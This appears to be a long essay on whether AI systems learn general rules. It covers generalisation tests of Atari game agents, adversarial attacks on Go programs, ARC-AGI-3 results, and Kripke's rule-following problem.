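In other respects, Schema Networks had an advantage, because its developers ran the comparison and gave it the objects ready-made. To compensate, they gave one version of A3C extra inputs that marked the type of object at each pixel and the position of every part of the paddle. With these inputs, its average score rose from 0.60 to 11.10 with the raised paddle but fell slightly with the middle wall. Difficulty recognising objects may partly explain A3C's low scores, but even with the paddle's exact position as an input, it did not play nearly as well as Schema Networks.

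Gorodetskiy, Shlychkova and Panov (2020) later built a similar system, described in *Delta Schema Network in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, which also received the type of object at each pixel. They trained it on Breakout with one ball, and it scored about as well with two, without further training. In some games, it failed to clear the wall because, once it had broken through to the top, it could no longer find a reward to plan for. If the remaining bricks were too many steps away, then a system with the right rules failed because it couldn't look far enough ahead. That would be a limit on performance, like running out of memory in a long sum.

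### Did the agent know what a paddle is?

Marcus takes the failures with the raised paddle and the middle wall as evidence that DeepMind's agents never had concepts such as "wall" and "paddle". He argues that the system learned what to do in a narrow range of situations, and that crediting it with understanding tunnels is what animal psychologists call an overattribution. He acknowledges that Vicarious tested A3C, not DQN, the 2015 agent in the video. The results therefore apply to DQN only if similar training produces similar weaknesses.

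The evidence against A3C is fairly strong under the evidential version of the uniformity argument, which depends on how often a system that had the rule would fail the same test. That rate is hard to estimate for long sums, because even a good adder makes slips, but Schema Networks provide an estimate for the raised paddle. They had learned how the ball and paddle interact, and they did at least as well after the paddle was raised as before. An agent that had learned the same thing and could plan with it should seldom fail, so a failure is strong evidence that the agent either had not learned it or could not plan with it.

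But an agent trained at only one paddle height doesn't need to represent height to earn points. Training rewards good moves on the screens the agent sees, and on those screens "meet the ball where the paddle is" and "meet the ball at the bottom row" produce the same moves. The network can learn either rule, much as Marcus's own network could fit its even numbers by always writing 0 at the end. Kansky and colleagues themselves say A3C's low scores come "as no surprise", because the policy it had learned no longer applied.

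People adapt to a raised paddle, but they have spent years catching, hitting and dodging things at different heights. A3C started with random weights and was trained only on Breakout. A fairer comparison would be with a person who had only ever seen objects move on this one screen, and nobody knows how such a person would play.

This reply explains why the agent didn't learn to handle other heights, but it doesn't show that the agent could handle them. So Marcus is right about what this agent had learned, as long as having the concept of a paddle includes recognising that it can be higher up. The experiment doesn't support the broader conclusion that an agent trained by this method could never learn to use the paddle at different heights, because this agent was trained with the paddle at only one height.

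It is also unclear which part of the agent's play failed. Suppose the ball is 40 pixels above the paddle and moves 2 pixels down and 1 pixel to the right per frame. It reaches the paddle after 20 frames, 20 pixels to the right. If the paddle is 4 pixels higher, the ball arrives after 18 frames, 18 pixels to the right. An agent that went to the old landing point would be only 2 pixels off, and a paddle a few pixels wide might still catch the ball.

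Aiming for the old height may therefore not be enough to explain an average near zero. The agent may also have failed to detect its own paddle at the new height. Networks that play from images usually begin with layers that detect the same shapes everywhere on the screen, but later layers often have separate weights for each location. The weights for the rows above the paddle's original position would have been trained on balls passing through, but never on a paddle there.

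### Later tests of Breakout agents

Gamrian and Goldberg found that a Breakout agent can fail just because it misreads the screen. They tested their A3C agent, which had scored 302, with only the background changed, for example by adding diagonal lines or a rectangle the size of a brick. The changes didn't affect the ball, the paddle or how points were scored, but the agent's score fell to between 0 and 3.

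The researchers then trained a second network to redraw each altered image in the style of the original game. Without further training, the agent scored between 300 and 362 when it played from the redrawn images. These figures may be slightly high, because the researchers used game scores to choose the best version of the redrawing network. Still, the agent had evidently kept its ability to play and needed only images in the original style. Someone who saw the scores of 0 to 3 could easily have concluded that it had never learned Breakout.

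The same method could help explain the raised-paddle result. A program could redraw each frame with the paddle at its old height and the ball lowered by the same amount. If the agent then caught the ball as reliably as before, that would suggest it still has the skill of catching but fails to apply it at a new height.

Correcting the images worked better than training the agent further. When Gamrian and Goldberg continued to train it on the altered games, it took as long to learn them as a new agent did, and sometimes longer. A person who knew how to play would hardly need to relearn the game because of some lines in the background. So although the agent could still play, its skill depended heavily on how the screen looked.

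Foley, Tosch and colleagues (2018) tested tunnelling directly in *ToyBox*. They rebuilt Breakout so that they could stop a game, rearrange it and let the agent continue. They trained two agents with a common reinforcement-learning method called PPO, one for 10 million steps and one for 50 million. For each brick in the wall, they removed the rest of its column, so that one more hit would complete a tunnel, and measured how long each agent took to hit that brick.

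However the bricks were arranged, the agent with less training sent the ball mostly to the right side of the screen, and the other sent it mostly to the centre column. An agent that understood tunnels should have finished any of them quickly. Foley and colleagues rejected the claim that the agents could exploit tunnels in general, and concluded that they were good at making only one.

An agent that always digs in the same place fits Google's original description of a tunnel at one end of the wall, but not the video's claim that the agent had realised what tunnels are good for. The agents tested were not the 2015 agent, so the test can't establish what DQN had learned. It does show that an agent can seem to tunnel on purpose when it is mostly repeating a habit.

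The same agents did better when the researchers changed the angle at which the ball first moved. *Toybox* (Tosch, Clary and colleagues, 2019) describes tests with 72 starting angles, five degrees apart, most of which the agent had probably never met in training. The agents coped with nearly all of them. They scored nothing when the ball started horizontally, but no player could have scored, because the ball bounced from side to side and never came near the paddle or the bricks. When the ball started vertically, an agent sometimes kept hitting it straight up and down without making progress.

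So these agents had learned more than a fixed sequence of moves, since they could catch a ball from unfamiliar directions. But they couldn't aim it at a new target. A yes-or-no answer to whether they had learned Breakout would miss this difference.

Attempts to see the strategy inside the network have given mixed results. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) used heat maps, which show how much each part of the image influences an agent's choice. Early in the game, the ball was almost the only bright area. Later, the area above the bricks stayed bright even when the ball was below the wall, which the researchers took as clear evidence that the agent was trying to keep the ball up there.

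Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, tested that kind of interpretation on another agent by moving the bricks. A tunnel in its original position was bright on the heat map. If the agent was looking for tunnels, the bright area should have moved with the tunnel when the researchers shifted the bricks sideways or mirrored the whole screen, but it changed instead. The agent seemed to respond to the place where tunnels usually appeared at least as much as to the tunnel itself. A heat map doesn't show where the agent would have sent the ball, but this result fits the habits that Foley and colleagues observed.

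### Breakout and addition compared

A raised paddle and a long sum both test whether a system can go beyond its training, but they differ in ways that affect what a failure means:

| | Long addition | Breakout with a raised paddle |
|---|---|---|
| What stays the same | The sum of any two digits and the carry | How the ball bounces and the paddle moves |
| What changes | The number of columns | The position of one object |
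| Extra work | One more step for each column | None |
| Who decides what is correct | Arithmetic | The game's scoring, and whoever chooses the variation |
| What training shows | Usually sums of several lengths | One paddle height |

When adding numbers, following the rule produces the answer. A network that has learned to add columns and carry only needs a way to line up the digits and keep going. Breakout's rules determine how things move, but a player also needs a policy for choosing moves, and the best policy changes when the paddle is moved even though the rules don't. Kansky and colleagues say that A3C failed to recognise the dynamics common to all the versions, but its training never directly required it to do so, because it earned points for good moves and not for correct predictions about the ball.

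The rules of addition also determine the right answer to a sum of any length, and a hundred-digit sum is clearly still addition. In Breakout, the experimenters have to decide which changes leave the game the same. Most people would probably agree that raising the paddle does, but juggling three balls without any bricks is arguably a different game. A3C's average score of −39.35 on the juggling task is therefore weaker evidence that it hadn't learned Breakout, although Schema Networks' success at catching the balls is still impressive.

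The arithmetic and Breakout cases differ most in what the training could have taught. Training on sums of one to fifteen digits gives a network some evidence that the same steps work at different lengths, but a Breakout agent trained with the paddle at only one height has no evidence about other heights. The nearest counterpart in arithmetic is probably Shintani's small network, which was trained on two-digit sums in a single format and failed when the sums had an extra zero.

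The test with good and bad bricks comes closer to addition in this respect. The bad bricks moved around during training, so the agent could have learned that points depended on colour, not position. A3C still showed no preference for the good half of the wall. That failure is harder to excuse than the one with the raised paddle, but it is less dramatic, since even Schema Networks averaged only 5.77. Because the bad bricks were scattered among the good ones during training, aiming at particular colours may also have been too difficult to be worth learning.

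To find out whether an agent can learn to use the paddle at any height, researchers would have to vary the height during training. They might train the agent with the paddle 0, 4, 8 and 12 pixels above its usual position, then test it at 6 and 20. Success at 6 would show only that the agent could handle heights between those it had trained on. Playing at 20 would be like adding numbers longer than any in training, and failure there would be much better evidence than Vicarious had that the agent couldn't learn the general rule from its experience.

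## Do game-playing agents fail because they rely on shortcuts?

An agent may do badly in a changed game because the new version is harder. If the ball in Breakout moves faster, good human players score less too, so a lower score is weak evidence of what a player had learned. Making the game easier rules out this explanation. A player who can guide a chicken across a busy road should have no trouble when the cars stop moving.

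In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on games changed in this way. They count a change as a simplification if it doesn't lower people's scores. An agent that had learned the game properly should seldom fail a simplified version, so under the evidential version of the uniformity argument, failure is strong evidence that the agent had learned something else. Blüml and colleagues conclude that their agents had learned shortcuts, which produce good moves in training but stop working when the game changes.

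### Easier games, lower scores

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so the researchers changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. Their collection, HackAtari, contains more than 200 variations of at least 33 games. For example:

- In Freeway, the player gets a chicken across ten lanes of traffic. One variation stops every car.
- In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs to her joey. One variation removes the monkeys that punch her and the coconuts they throw.
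- In Frostbite, the player jumps between drifting blocks of ice. One variation lines the blocks up and keeps them still.

The researchers tested six types of agent that play from the screen image, including DQN, PPO and IMPALA. The agents had trained on the original games for 200 million frames, or about 39 days of continuous play at 60 frames per second. They then played 32 variations of 17 games without further training. Every type of agent scored much lower on average than it had on the original games.

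For comparison, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variation of each. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the changed version for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another. According to its appendix, 160 people completed the study, and 128 remained after the researchers excluded those who stopped playing or had technical problems. Either way, there were only eight or nine people per game.

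The average scores before and after some of the changes were:

| Game and change | People | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, cars stopped | 17.7 → 35.8 | 31 → 7.6 | 33 → 35 |
| Kangaroo, dangers removed | 460 → 2,431 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 |
| Pong, opponent freezes | −15.2 → −12.2 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 8.4 → 10.3 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 |
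| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 238 → 287 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 997 → 674 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 |

People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the change added police cars, and clearly in Ms. Pac-Man, so the changes to those two games may not be simplifications. IMPALA was the most robust of the six types of agent, but it lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games.

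These percentages measure how far a player's lead over random play changed:

change = (lead in the changed game − lead in the original) ÷ lead in the original

In Pong, random play scored −20.6 in both versions. PPO's lead over random play fell by 85 per cent, from 38.6 points to 5.6, while people's lead rose by 55 per cent, from 5.4 points to 8.4. But people had played the original game poorly, and PPO scored about as well in the modified version as they had in the original. In the recoloured version of Breakout, IMPALA lost three-quarters of its score but still easily beat people.

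The results show that the agents' skill often depended on details of the original game that people could do without. They don't show that people play these games better than the agents do, and IMPALA's typical score across the variations was even above a benchmark set by professional game testers.

### Following the other paddle

In Pong, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and a player scores when the other misses. The computer-controlled opponent follows the ball up and down, so its paddle is usually at about the same height as the ball. An agent could return the ball by watching it or by copying the height of the opponent's paddle, and both methods earn points in training.

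Heat maps can't show whether the agent follows the ball or copies the opponent's paddle, because they highlight the ball and both paddles. The HackAtari version separates the two methods by freezing the opponent while the ball travels towards the agent. Suppose the opponent hits the ball at a height of 90, and the ball reaches the agent's side at a height of 60. In the original game, the opponent would follow the ball down to about 60. In the changed game, it stays at 90, and an agent that copies it will miss.

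When the opponent was frozen, five of the six types of agent went from winning to losing heavily, although freezing it should make the game easier, if anything, because it has less time to reach the next ball. DQN, for example, went from winning by 19 points to losing by 15. IMPALA's score hardly changed, so it evidently depended less on the opponent's movements. This is an exception to Blüml and colleagues' claim that agents rely on shortcuts whatever the learning method.

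The collapse doesn't fully establish what the other five were doing. They had never seen the opponent stand still while the ball approached, and the unfamiliar picture could have upset their play in some other way. Earlier work that Blüml and colleagues cite found that hiding the opponent also lowers scores, but hiding it also makes the picture unfamiliar. A more direct test would hold the opponent's paddle at several heights. If the agent's paddle moved to match each one, the agent would clearly be copying it.

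In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) had already trained new PPO agents on the version with the frozen opponent. These agents won by 18 points on average, while agents trained on the original game lost on the frozen-opponent version by about 13. PPO can therefore learn to return the ball without copying the opponent, but ordinary Pong does not require it to. The Breakout agents that failed with a raised paddle had similarly trained at only one paddle height.

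### Fewer dangers and fewer points

The study describes a specific shortcut only for Pong. The agents' scores of zero in Kangaroo probably have another explanation. Removing the monkeys makes the climb safer, but it also removes the agents' main source of points. The mother kangaroo earns points for punching monkeys, collecting fruit and reaching her joey, and Blüml and colleagues report that agents prefer fighting to rescuing the joey.

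An agent that has learned to punch monkeys has learned what the scoring rewards, so it seems odd to call this a shortcut. It has failed to learn the goal the game's designers intended, which a person can work out from the story. Its score of zero is good evidence that it can't or won't climb to the joey, but poor evidence of whether it can score points in the version of Kangaroo it was trained on.

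The earlier HackAtari paper gives another reason to be careful, because PPO agents that Delfosse and colleagues trained from the beginning on the safe version of Kangaroo also scored zero. Agents trained on Donkey Kong without its rolling barrels scored zero too, although every person tested on that version got 50,000 points. The agents trained for only 10 million frames and presumably never came across a reward by chance. A change can therefore make a game easier for someone who knows the goal but harder for a program that has to discover it.

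Freeway has no such complication, because every crossing earns a point in both versions. With the cars stopped, DQN and two related agents typically scored zero. They may have learned to wait for a car to pass. If an agent waits in front of a stopped car, the screen doesn't change, so an agent that always makes the same move in the same situation will keep waiting. Recording the agents' moves would show whether this happened. Whatever the cause, the failure is hard to excuse, because the agents only had to keep moving up.

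### Knowledge, practice and eyesight

As in Breakout, people use knowledge from outside the game. They know that a parked car won't run them over and that a mother kangaroo probably wants to reach her joey. Blüml and colleagues accept that this kind of knowledge matters and recommend building some of it into agents.

The researchers compare the agents with people mainly to check that the changed games aren't harder. Critics could reasonably call the comparison unfair if the researchers had claimed that people learn more than agents from the same experience, but they didn't. The Freeway agents' failure to cross a road with no moving cars needs explaining regardless of where people's ability to cross it came from.

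The human scores are less reliable as a measure of zero-shot transfer, because people could learn while they played the changed version and the agents could not. The players had also spent about half an hour on the original game, so some of their improvement may be due to practice, and no comparison group continued with the original. At least some players also received a description of the change in advance, such as the statement on the Freeway example page that all cars are stopped.

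Practice is unlikely to explain why people scored five times as many points in Kangaroo, but it could explain the small improvements in Breakout and Pong. The researchers logged all the games, so they could check whether practice mattered by counting only each person's first attempt at the changed version.

The agents may also have failed because they could not recognize objects on the screen. PPO kept its score in Breakout when all the bricks turned red, but lost nearly all of it when the paddle and ball did. This agent receives the screen in greyscale, so a new colour changes how bright an object looks. It may still have learned where to move the paddle but been unable to find the ball. Gamrian and Goldberg's Breakout agent had this kind of problem, since it recovered when a program redrew the screen in its original style.

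Agents that receive a list of objects, or an image marking where the objects are, can help to test this explanation. Colour changes hardly affected these agents, although they too used PPO, so poor perception probably does explain why colour changes made other agents fail. But most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in the object-based agents' performance. The best of them, SCoBots, choose moves through a decision tree, a series of simple tests on the objects' properties. They lost about 20 per cent overall, and less than 30 per cent in 9 of the 15 games. Knowing where the objects are therefore helps, but an agent can still learn the wrong way to respond to them.

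### Training on more than one version

Long before HackAtari, researchers had looked for ways to make agents less dependent on one version of a game. In 2018, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling argued that DQN could transfer to new versions of Atari games if its training included regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training examples too closely. Other researchers varied the levels used in training. CoinRun, a game in which the player runs to collect a coin, generates new levels with different layouts and backgrounds.

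An agent trained on many levels can't rely on the layout of any one of them. But Delfosse and colleagues recount that when the coin was always at the far end of the training levels, agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to the coin. Both rules again fit the training equally well. Moving the coin would distinguish them, but varying the rest of the layout doesn't.

*Probing Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning without Task Engineering* (Rusu, Flennerhag and colleagues, 2022) tested agents on changes made by the games' original designers. Atari's cartridges often included several versions of a game, many meant to challenge people who had mastered the basic one. The researchers used all 72 versions of Space Invaders, Breakout and Freeway. They trained a descendant of DQN on each basic game for 200 million steps, then tested it on the other versions.

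Because many of these versions are harder, raw scores would be misleading. The researchers therefore compared each transferred agent with a specialist, an agent that had trained on the new version for just as long:

relative score = score of the transferred agent ÷ score of the specialist

The transferred agents usually did worse than the specialists, but they kept a surprising amount of their skill, especially in Breakout. In Timed Breakout, where the player must clear one wall as fast as possible, some beat the specialists. In Space Invaders, one of the most damaging changes was a switch that widened the player's cannon, making it easier to hit. The effect of a change often depended on the other changes made with it, so an agent that copes with two changes separately may fail when they occur together.

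Rusu and colleagues then let the transferred agents train on each new version for 10 million steps, a twentieth of the specialists' training. They usually did better than both the unadapted agent and a new agent trained for the same 10 million steps. They had therefore learned something reusable from the basic game, even where their first attempts at a new version were poor. Gamrian and Goldberg's agent, by contrast, relearned altered versions of Breakout no faster than a new agent did. Rusu and colleagues report only the best three agents from each search over training settings, so their results may look somewhat more dependable than they are.

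One version of Breakout hides the bricks and shows them briefly when the ball hits one, so a person has to remember where they are to aim. Specialists trained with hidden bricks scored about as well as those trained with visible ones. The more likely explanation seems to be that neither group aimed much, like the agents that always tunnelled in the same place, though the specialists trained with hidden bricks may have had good ways of keeping track of the wall.

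### Rings of stones in Go

Even programs that play better than any human can have such gaps. In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attacking program learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo often treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it. The attacking program otherwise played weakly and lost to amateurs. People also learned to beat KataGo with the same method.

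The rule of capture is the same for a ring as for any other group, and KataGo's software applies it correctly when removing stones from the board. The failure is a systematic error in the neural network's evaluation of which groups are in danger. Ordinary testing would miss this error because strong players seldom make such rings in normal games.

The obvious repair is to train the program on positions with rings. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, along with repeated training against new attackers and a different type of network. Some of these repairs stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers defeated all three, mostly with other kinds of ring. The extra training seems to have taught the programs more examples of dangerous rings without giving them a general way to recognise one.

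### Games without instructions

Large language models have recently become good at some games that nobody has explained to them. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. In tests with people, human players solved every game. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published on 3 September 2026 by the organisation that runs the test, gives two very different scores for the same model. They depend on the harness, the software that connects the model to the game:

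| Harness | What the model keeps between moves | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Notes that it chooses to carry forward | 62.7% |
| Provider Adapter | Its earlier reasoning, compressed when the record gets long | 99.9% |

Astra used its highest reasoning setting for the first score and a lower one for the second. The difference in settings can't explain the gap, because Astra also scored 98.6 per cent with the Provider Adapter at the highest setting. At medium effort, it scored 38.6 per cent with the standard harness and 98.4 per cent with the adapter.

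Much of the apparent inability to solve the games was therefore a memory problem. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI reports a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six once it could keep its earlier reasoning. OpenAI was testing its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra support the same explanation.

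Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the objection that rival developers can't use the adapter. That is a good reason not to rank Astra's 99.9 per cent against other models' standard scores, but Astra still solved the games, just as a person who uses paper and pencil still solves a puzzle.

Astra also used fewer moves than the median human player on 96 per cent of the levels. ARC Prize reports that the model wrote down the mechanics of each game as logical rules and invented a shorthand to track the situation. These notes probably helped, since the model did much better when it could keep its reasoning.

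An Atari agent in the HackAtari study had to play a changed game using only what it had already learned. Astra could investigate each new game as it played, more like the people who had 15 minutes with the changed version. It also had as much time as it needed between moves, and its training covered far more than one game. Its success shows that a system based on a neural network can work out unfamiliar games, which the Atari agents' failures might have cast doubt on. It doesn't show how Astra would respond to a change in a game it had already learned. To test that, researchers could move one object or change one rule after Astra finishes a game, then count how many moves it takes to detect the change.

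## Which rule does a system follow if it is right only up to a certain size?

Everyone has done only a limited number of additions, and some numbers are too long for anyone to add in a lifetime. We still say that people who can add follow a rule that covers numbers of every length. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke asked what makes this true, drawing on an argument he found in Wittgenstein's later work. The uniformity argument rests on the assumption that there is a fact about which rule a system has learned, and Kripke's problem is that such a fact is hard to find.

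### Plus and quus

Suppose that someone has never added a number as large as 57, and now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. Kripke imagines a sceptic who says that the answer should have been 5, because the person has always used "plus" to mean a different function, quus:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum the person has done fits both functions. Most people have added numbers larger than 57, but everyone has a largest number they have ever added, and the sceptic can put the boundary just above it.

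The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, the sceptic also grants that the person remembers everything and calculates perfectly, and lets us cite any fact about the person's behaviour or mind. The sceptic asks which of these facts makes it true that the person meant plus. Kripke calls the sceptic's suggestion wild and no doubt false, but says that if it is false, some fact must show that it is.

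Saying that the person learned a general method, not a list of sums, doesn't settle which rule they follow, because the same question arises about the method. Suppose they add x and y by counting out x marbles and then y marbles, pushing the heaps together and counting them all. The sceptic answers that by "count" they may have meant "quount", which gives a different result for larger heaps. Similarly, in column addition, the instruction to continue until no columns are left could have meant "until the thirtieth column" if the person has never gone further.

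Marcus's even-number examples also fitted two rules, which he could tell apart by testing 1111. Similarly, a person who answers 125 to 68 + 57 does not give the original quus answer, which is 5. But other versions of quus depart from addition only at higher numbers, and no finite series of tests can rule them all out.

### What a person would answer

Many philosophers reply that meaning depends on what people would say, as well as on what they have said. A glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it is disposed to break. On the dispositional view, someone means addition by "plus" if they are disposed to give the sum when asked, even for numbers they are never asked to add.

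Kripke objects that dispositions are finite too. Some numbers are so long that a person would die before taking them in, so the person has no disposition to give their sum. The sceptic can then define a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers the person is disposed to add, and gives 5 for all other pairs. Every answer the person would give fits this function as well as it fits addition.

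People are also disposed to make mistakes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) describes Smith, who regularly forgets to carry and answers 28 when asked for 19 + 19. We want to say that Smith means addition and gets it wrong. But if his dispositions settle what he means, he means addition without carrying, and 28 is correct. The schoolchildren with bugs in their arithmetic make this case realistic. A teacher calls a bug an error because the child is trying to add, but the dispositional view has to explain what "trying to add" means.

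Kripke's remaining objection, which he thinks lies behind nearly all the others, is that how someone is disposed to answer doesn't determine how they ought to answer. Someone who means addition should answer 125 to 68 + 57, even if they are tired and would say 115. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, is less sure that this rules out every dispositional theory. He allows that a theory might succeed if it could pick out, without relying on the notion of meaning, the dispositions that match correct use, and explain why they set a standard. But he argues that no theory can pick them out in this way.

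### A machine that adds

Someone who means addition might try to settle which rule they follow by saying that they intend to answer as a certain adding machine would, since the machine's parts determine what it does. Kripke replies that any actual machine is finite and can break down. It gives only a limited number of answers before it wears out, and a slipping gear may change some of them.

Feser (2012) explains in *Kripke contra computationalism* that whether an output counts as a malfunction depends on which program the machine is running. If a machine prints 5 the first time it receives large numbers, it may be a faulty adder or a working quadder. We would normally ignore a broken machine's answers when working out which program it runs, but here we would already have to know the program to tell whether the machine is broken.

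Computers give odd answers to large sums even when nothing is broken. Many programs store each whole number in 32 binary digits, or bits, and in such a program 2,147,483,647 + 1 can come out as −2,147,483,648. A version with four bits shows why:

```
   111
   0111       7
 + 0001       1
 ------
   1000      −8
```

The places are worth 1, 2 and 4 from the right, as usual in binary, but the leftmost place is worth −8, so that the four bits can represent negative numbers. The adder carries correctly in every column. The last carry lands in the leftmost place, where the 1 stands for −8 instead of 8. With 32 bits, the leftmost place is worth −2,147,483,648, and for two positive numbers the rule is:

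answer = x + y, if x + y is at most 2,147,483,647

answer = x + y − 4,294,967,296, otherwise

We could say that the computer adds but has a limit, or that it correctly computes this other function, which programmers call wraparound addition, without that limit. Its answers fit both descriptions. We can't tell from the wiring which one is right either, because a program can also read the 32 bits as a number without a sign. The leftmost bit is then worth +2,147,483,648, and the same output is the correct sum.

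In practice, the answer depends on what people use the computer for. The definition of the Java programming language requires wraparound, so −2,147,483,648 is the correct result there. C leaves the result of such an overflow undefined, and a C program that relies on it is faulty. If a bank's program adds 1 to a balance and reports a huge debt, the result is wrong for the bank, whatever the language definition requires.

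A simple 32-bit adder is also a real version of the row of fifteen column adders imagined earlier. It has 32 one-bit adders and no mechanism for continuing past the last one. Anyone who says that the imagined row had not learned addition should presumably say that this chip doesn't have the full rule either. But a program can use the same chip to add longer numbers by splitting them into pieces and carrying from one piece to the next, as Python does. The computer can then add any numbers that fit in its memory, so the answer also depends on whether "the system" means the chip or the computer running the program.

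Kripke extended his argument to theories that compare the mind to a program. Burgess (2016), in *Kripke on Functionalism*, sets out Kripke's views from a transcript of a 1984 lecture. *Does Kripke's Argument Against Functionalism Undermine the Standard View* applies the argument to computers and warns that without an answer to it, we may never know exactly what computers are. That seems too pessimistic, since engineers can agree on everything a chip does without agreeing on which function it "really" computes.

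### Better conditions and bigger brains

Someone who thinks dispositions determine which rule a person follows can say that people would give the right sum under ideal conditions, with enough memory and a long enough life. Kripke replies that nobody knows what someone would do with a brain stuffed with extra matter. They might go insane, or start to follow a rule like quus. We could stipulate that the person would still carry out their intention to add, but that assumes they meant addition, which is what the sceptic questions.

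Boghossian reports an answer by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Physicists say that the volume of an ideal gas at a fixed temperature would vary inversely with its pressure. No real gas is ideal, and nobody knows everything that would be true if one were, but the law is still respectable science. Similarly, we may know that a person with unlimited memory would give the sum, even if we don't know everything else that would be true of them.

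This answers Kripke's complaint that we can't know enough about such a person, but Boghossian points out that some idealisations prove nothing. A much bigger and faster tortoise would overtake a hare, but that doesn't show that tortoises can outrun hares. Some imagined changes supply an ability instead of removing an obstacle to it, and in 1989 Boghossian thought it was up to Kripke to show that extra memory was one of them.

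By 2015, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Boghossian had come to think that the limit on the numbers people can add was a real problem for explaining rule-following by dispositions. Simon Blackburn had argued that a glass is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, although it would decay long before it got there. Boghossian replied that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person might need a brain the size of the universe to add immense numbers. With such a brain they could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would conclude from this that they have the potential to become world champion.

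The comparison is more convincing for mental arithmetic than for sums on paper. On paper, a longer sum takes more sheets and more time but not a bigger brain, which makes people more like the glass. A long enough sum would still take longer than any human body lasts, though, and using paper doesn't answer the sceptic. Blackburn says the right answer is the one the person would reach by repeating the procedures they are disposed to use. His critics reply that this assumes the person is following the procedure for addition rather than one that changes after some number of columns.

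Jared Warren proposed a more modest idealisation in 2020. On his view, people mean addition if they nearly always give the sum in normal situations, when they are not, say, drunk or exhausted, and if their proportion of other answers shrinks towards zero as they do more sums. This sensibly allows for slips. But an objection in the encyclopedia is that someone who meant a function like quus, and kept giving the sum by mistake, would pass the same test. To exclude that person, Warren would have to say that normal people mean addition, which is what he set out to explain.

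### Simplicity and structure

David Lewis defended what he called the naive solution, on which the person intends to add. Adding means going on in the same way when the numbers get big. Quadding means doing something different, and nothing in the person corresponds to an intention to change. Lewis held that some properties are more natural than others, and that quadding is a less natural thing to mean than adding because its definition joins two unlike cases with an "or".

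Boghossian doubts that naturalness carries over from physical properties to mathematical functions. Wraparound addition, for example, has two cases when written in ordinary numbers, but a chip can compute it without the extra circuitry needed to report an overflow. Which kind of addition is simpler, wraparound or ordinary, therefore depends on whether we describe them in numbers or in wiring.

Kripke and Crispin Wright also object that people know what they mean by "plus" without inferring it from their past answers, so they don't choose the simplest theory of their own behaviour. This seems a good point about how people know their own meaning, but it has less force when an observer studies somebody else or a machine. The observer does have to infer the rule, and scientists routinely prefer simpler explanations of the same data.

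The observer can also look inside the system, as researchers do when they search for circuits in a neural network. A chip that computed the original quus would need parts to detect numbers of 57 or more and replace the answer with 5. If a chip has no such parts, we have good reason to say it isn't built to compute quus. *Kripke on functionalism and automata* similarly argues that the standard account of how a physical system computes a function escapes Kripke's criticisms without being circular.

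The structure of a procedure rules out many of the sceptic's alternatives, including all those that require a part the machine doesn't have, but not every function that agrees with addition on the numbers the machine can handle. An adder with 32 columns has no part that determines what a 33rd column would do, so "addition with a limit" and "wraparound addition" both describe its structure correctly. Kripke would add that real wiring only approximates the engineer's diagram, so we still have to decide which departures from the diagram are faults.

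### Purpose and correction

A designer's purpose can determine which of a machine's answers are errors. A calculator with a broken key was still designed to add, so any answer it gives other than the sum is an error. But the sceptic can ask what makes it true that the designer meant addition, so this reply explains the machine's rule by relying on the designer's rule.

People have no designer, but some philosophers hold that evolution plays a similar role. On their view, what people mean by a word depends on how they would use it when their minds are working as evolution shaped them to. Boghossian objects that even a healthy mind makes mistakes when it starts from false beliefs. Someone might take a currawong, an Australian bird, for a magpie because they believe that only magpies live nearby. To exclude such mistakes, a theory would have to exclude every belief that could mislead the person.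 These beliefs are endless, and the theory would have to identify them by what they are about, which is what it was supposed to explain.

Kripke suggests, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that we give up looking for a fact about the individual. On this view, we can say that Jones means addition if his answers agree with ours often enough, especially on simple sums. His wrong answers mustn't often be bizarre, like 5 for 68 + 57, but should look like the results of our procedure with a mistake in it. Teachers judge pupils in much the same way. This standard allows for errors and doesn't require anyone to add correctly at every size.

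Some philosophers go further and hold that agreement with the community is what makes an answer correct. Boghossian objects that a whole community can make the same mistake. On a dark night, almost anyone might take a certain cow for a horse. If agreement made the use of a word correct, "horse" would mean "horse or cow". Communities are also finite, and none has agreed on the sum of two numbers too long to write down. So agreement can help us decide whether Jones adds as we do, but it can't determine the answers that none of us will ever reach.

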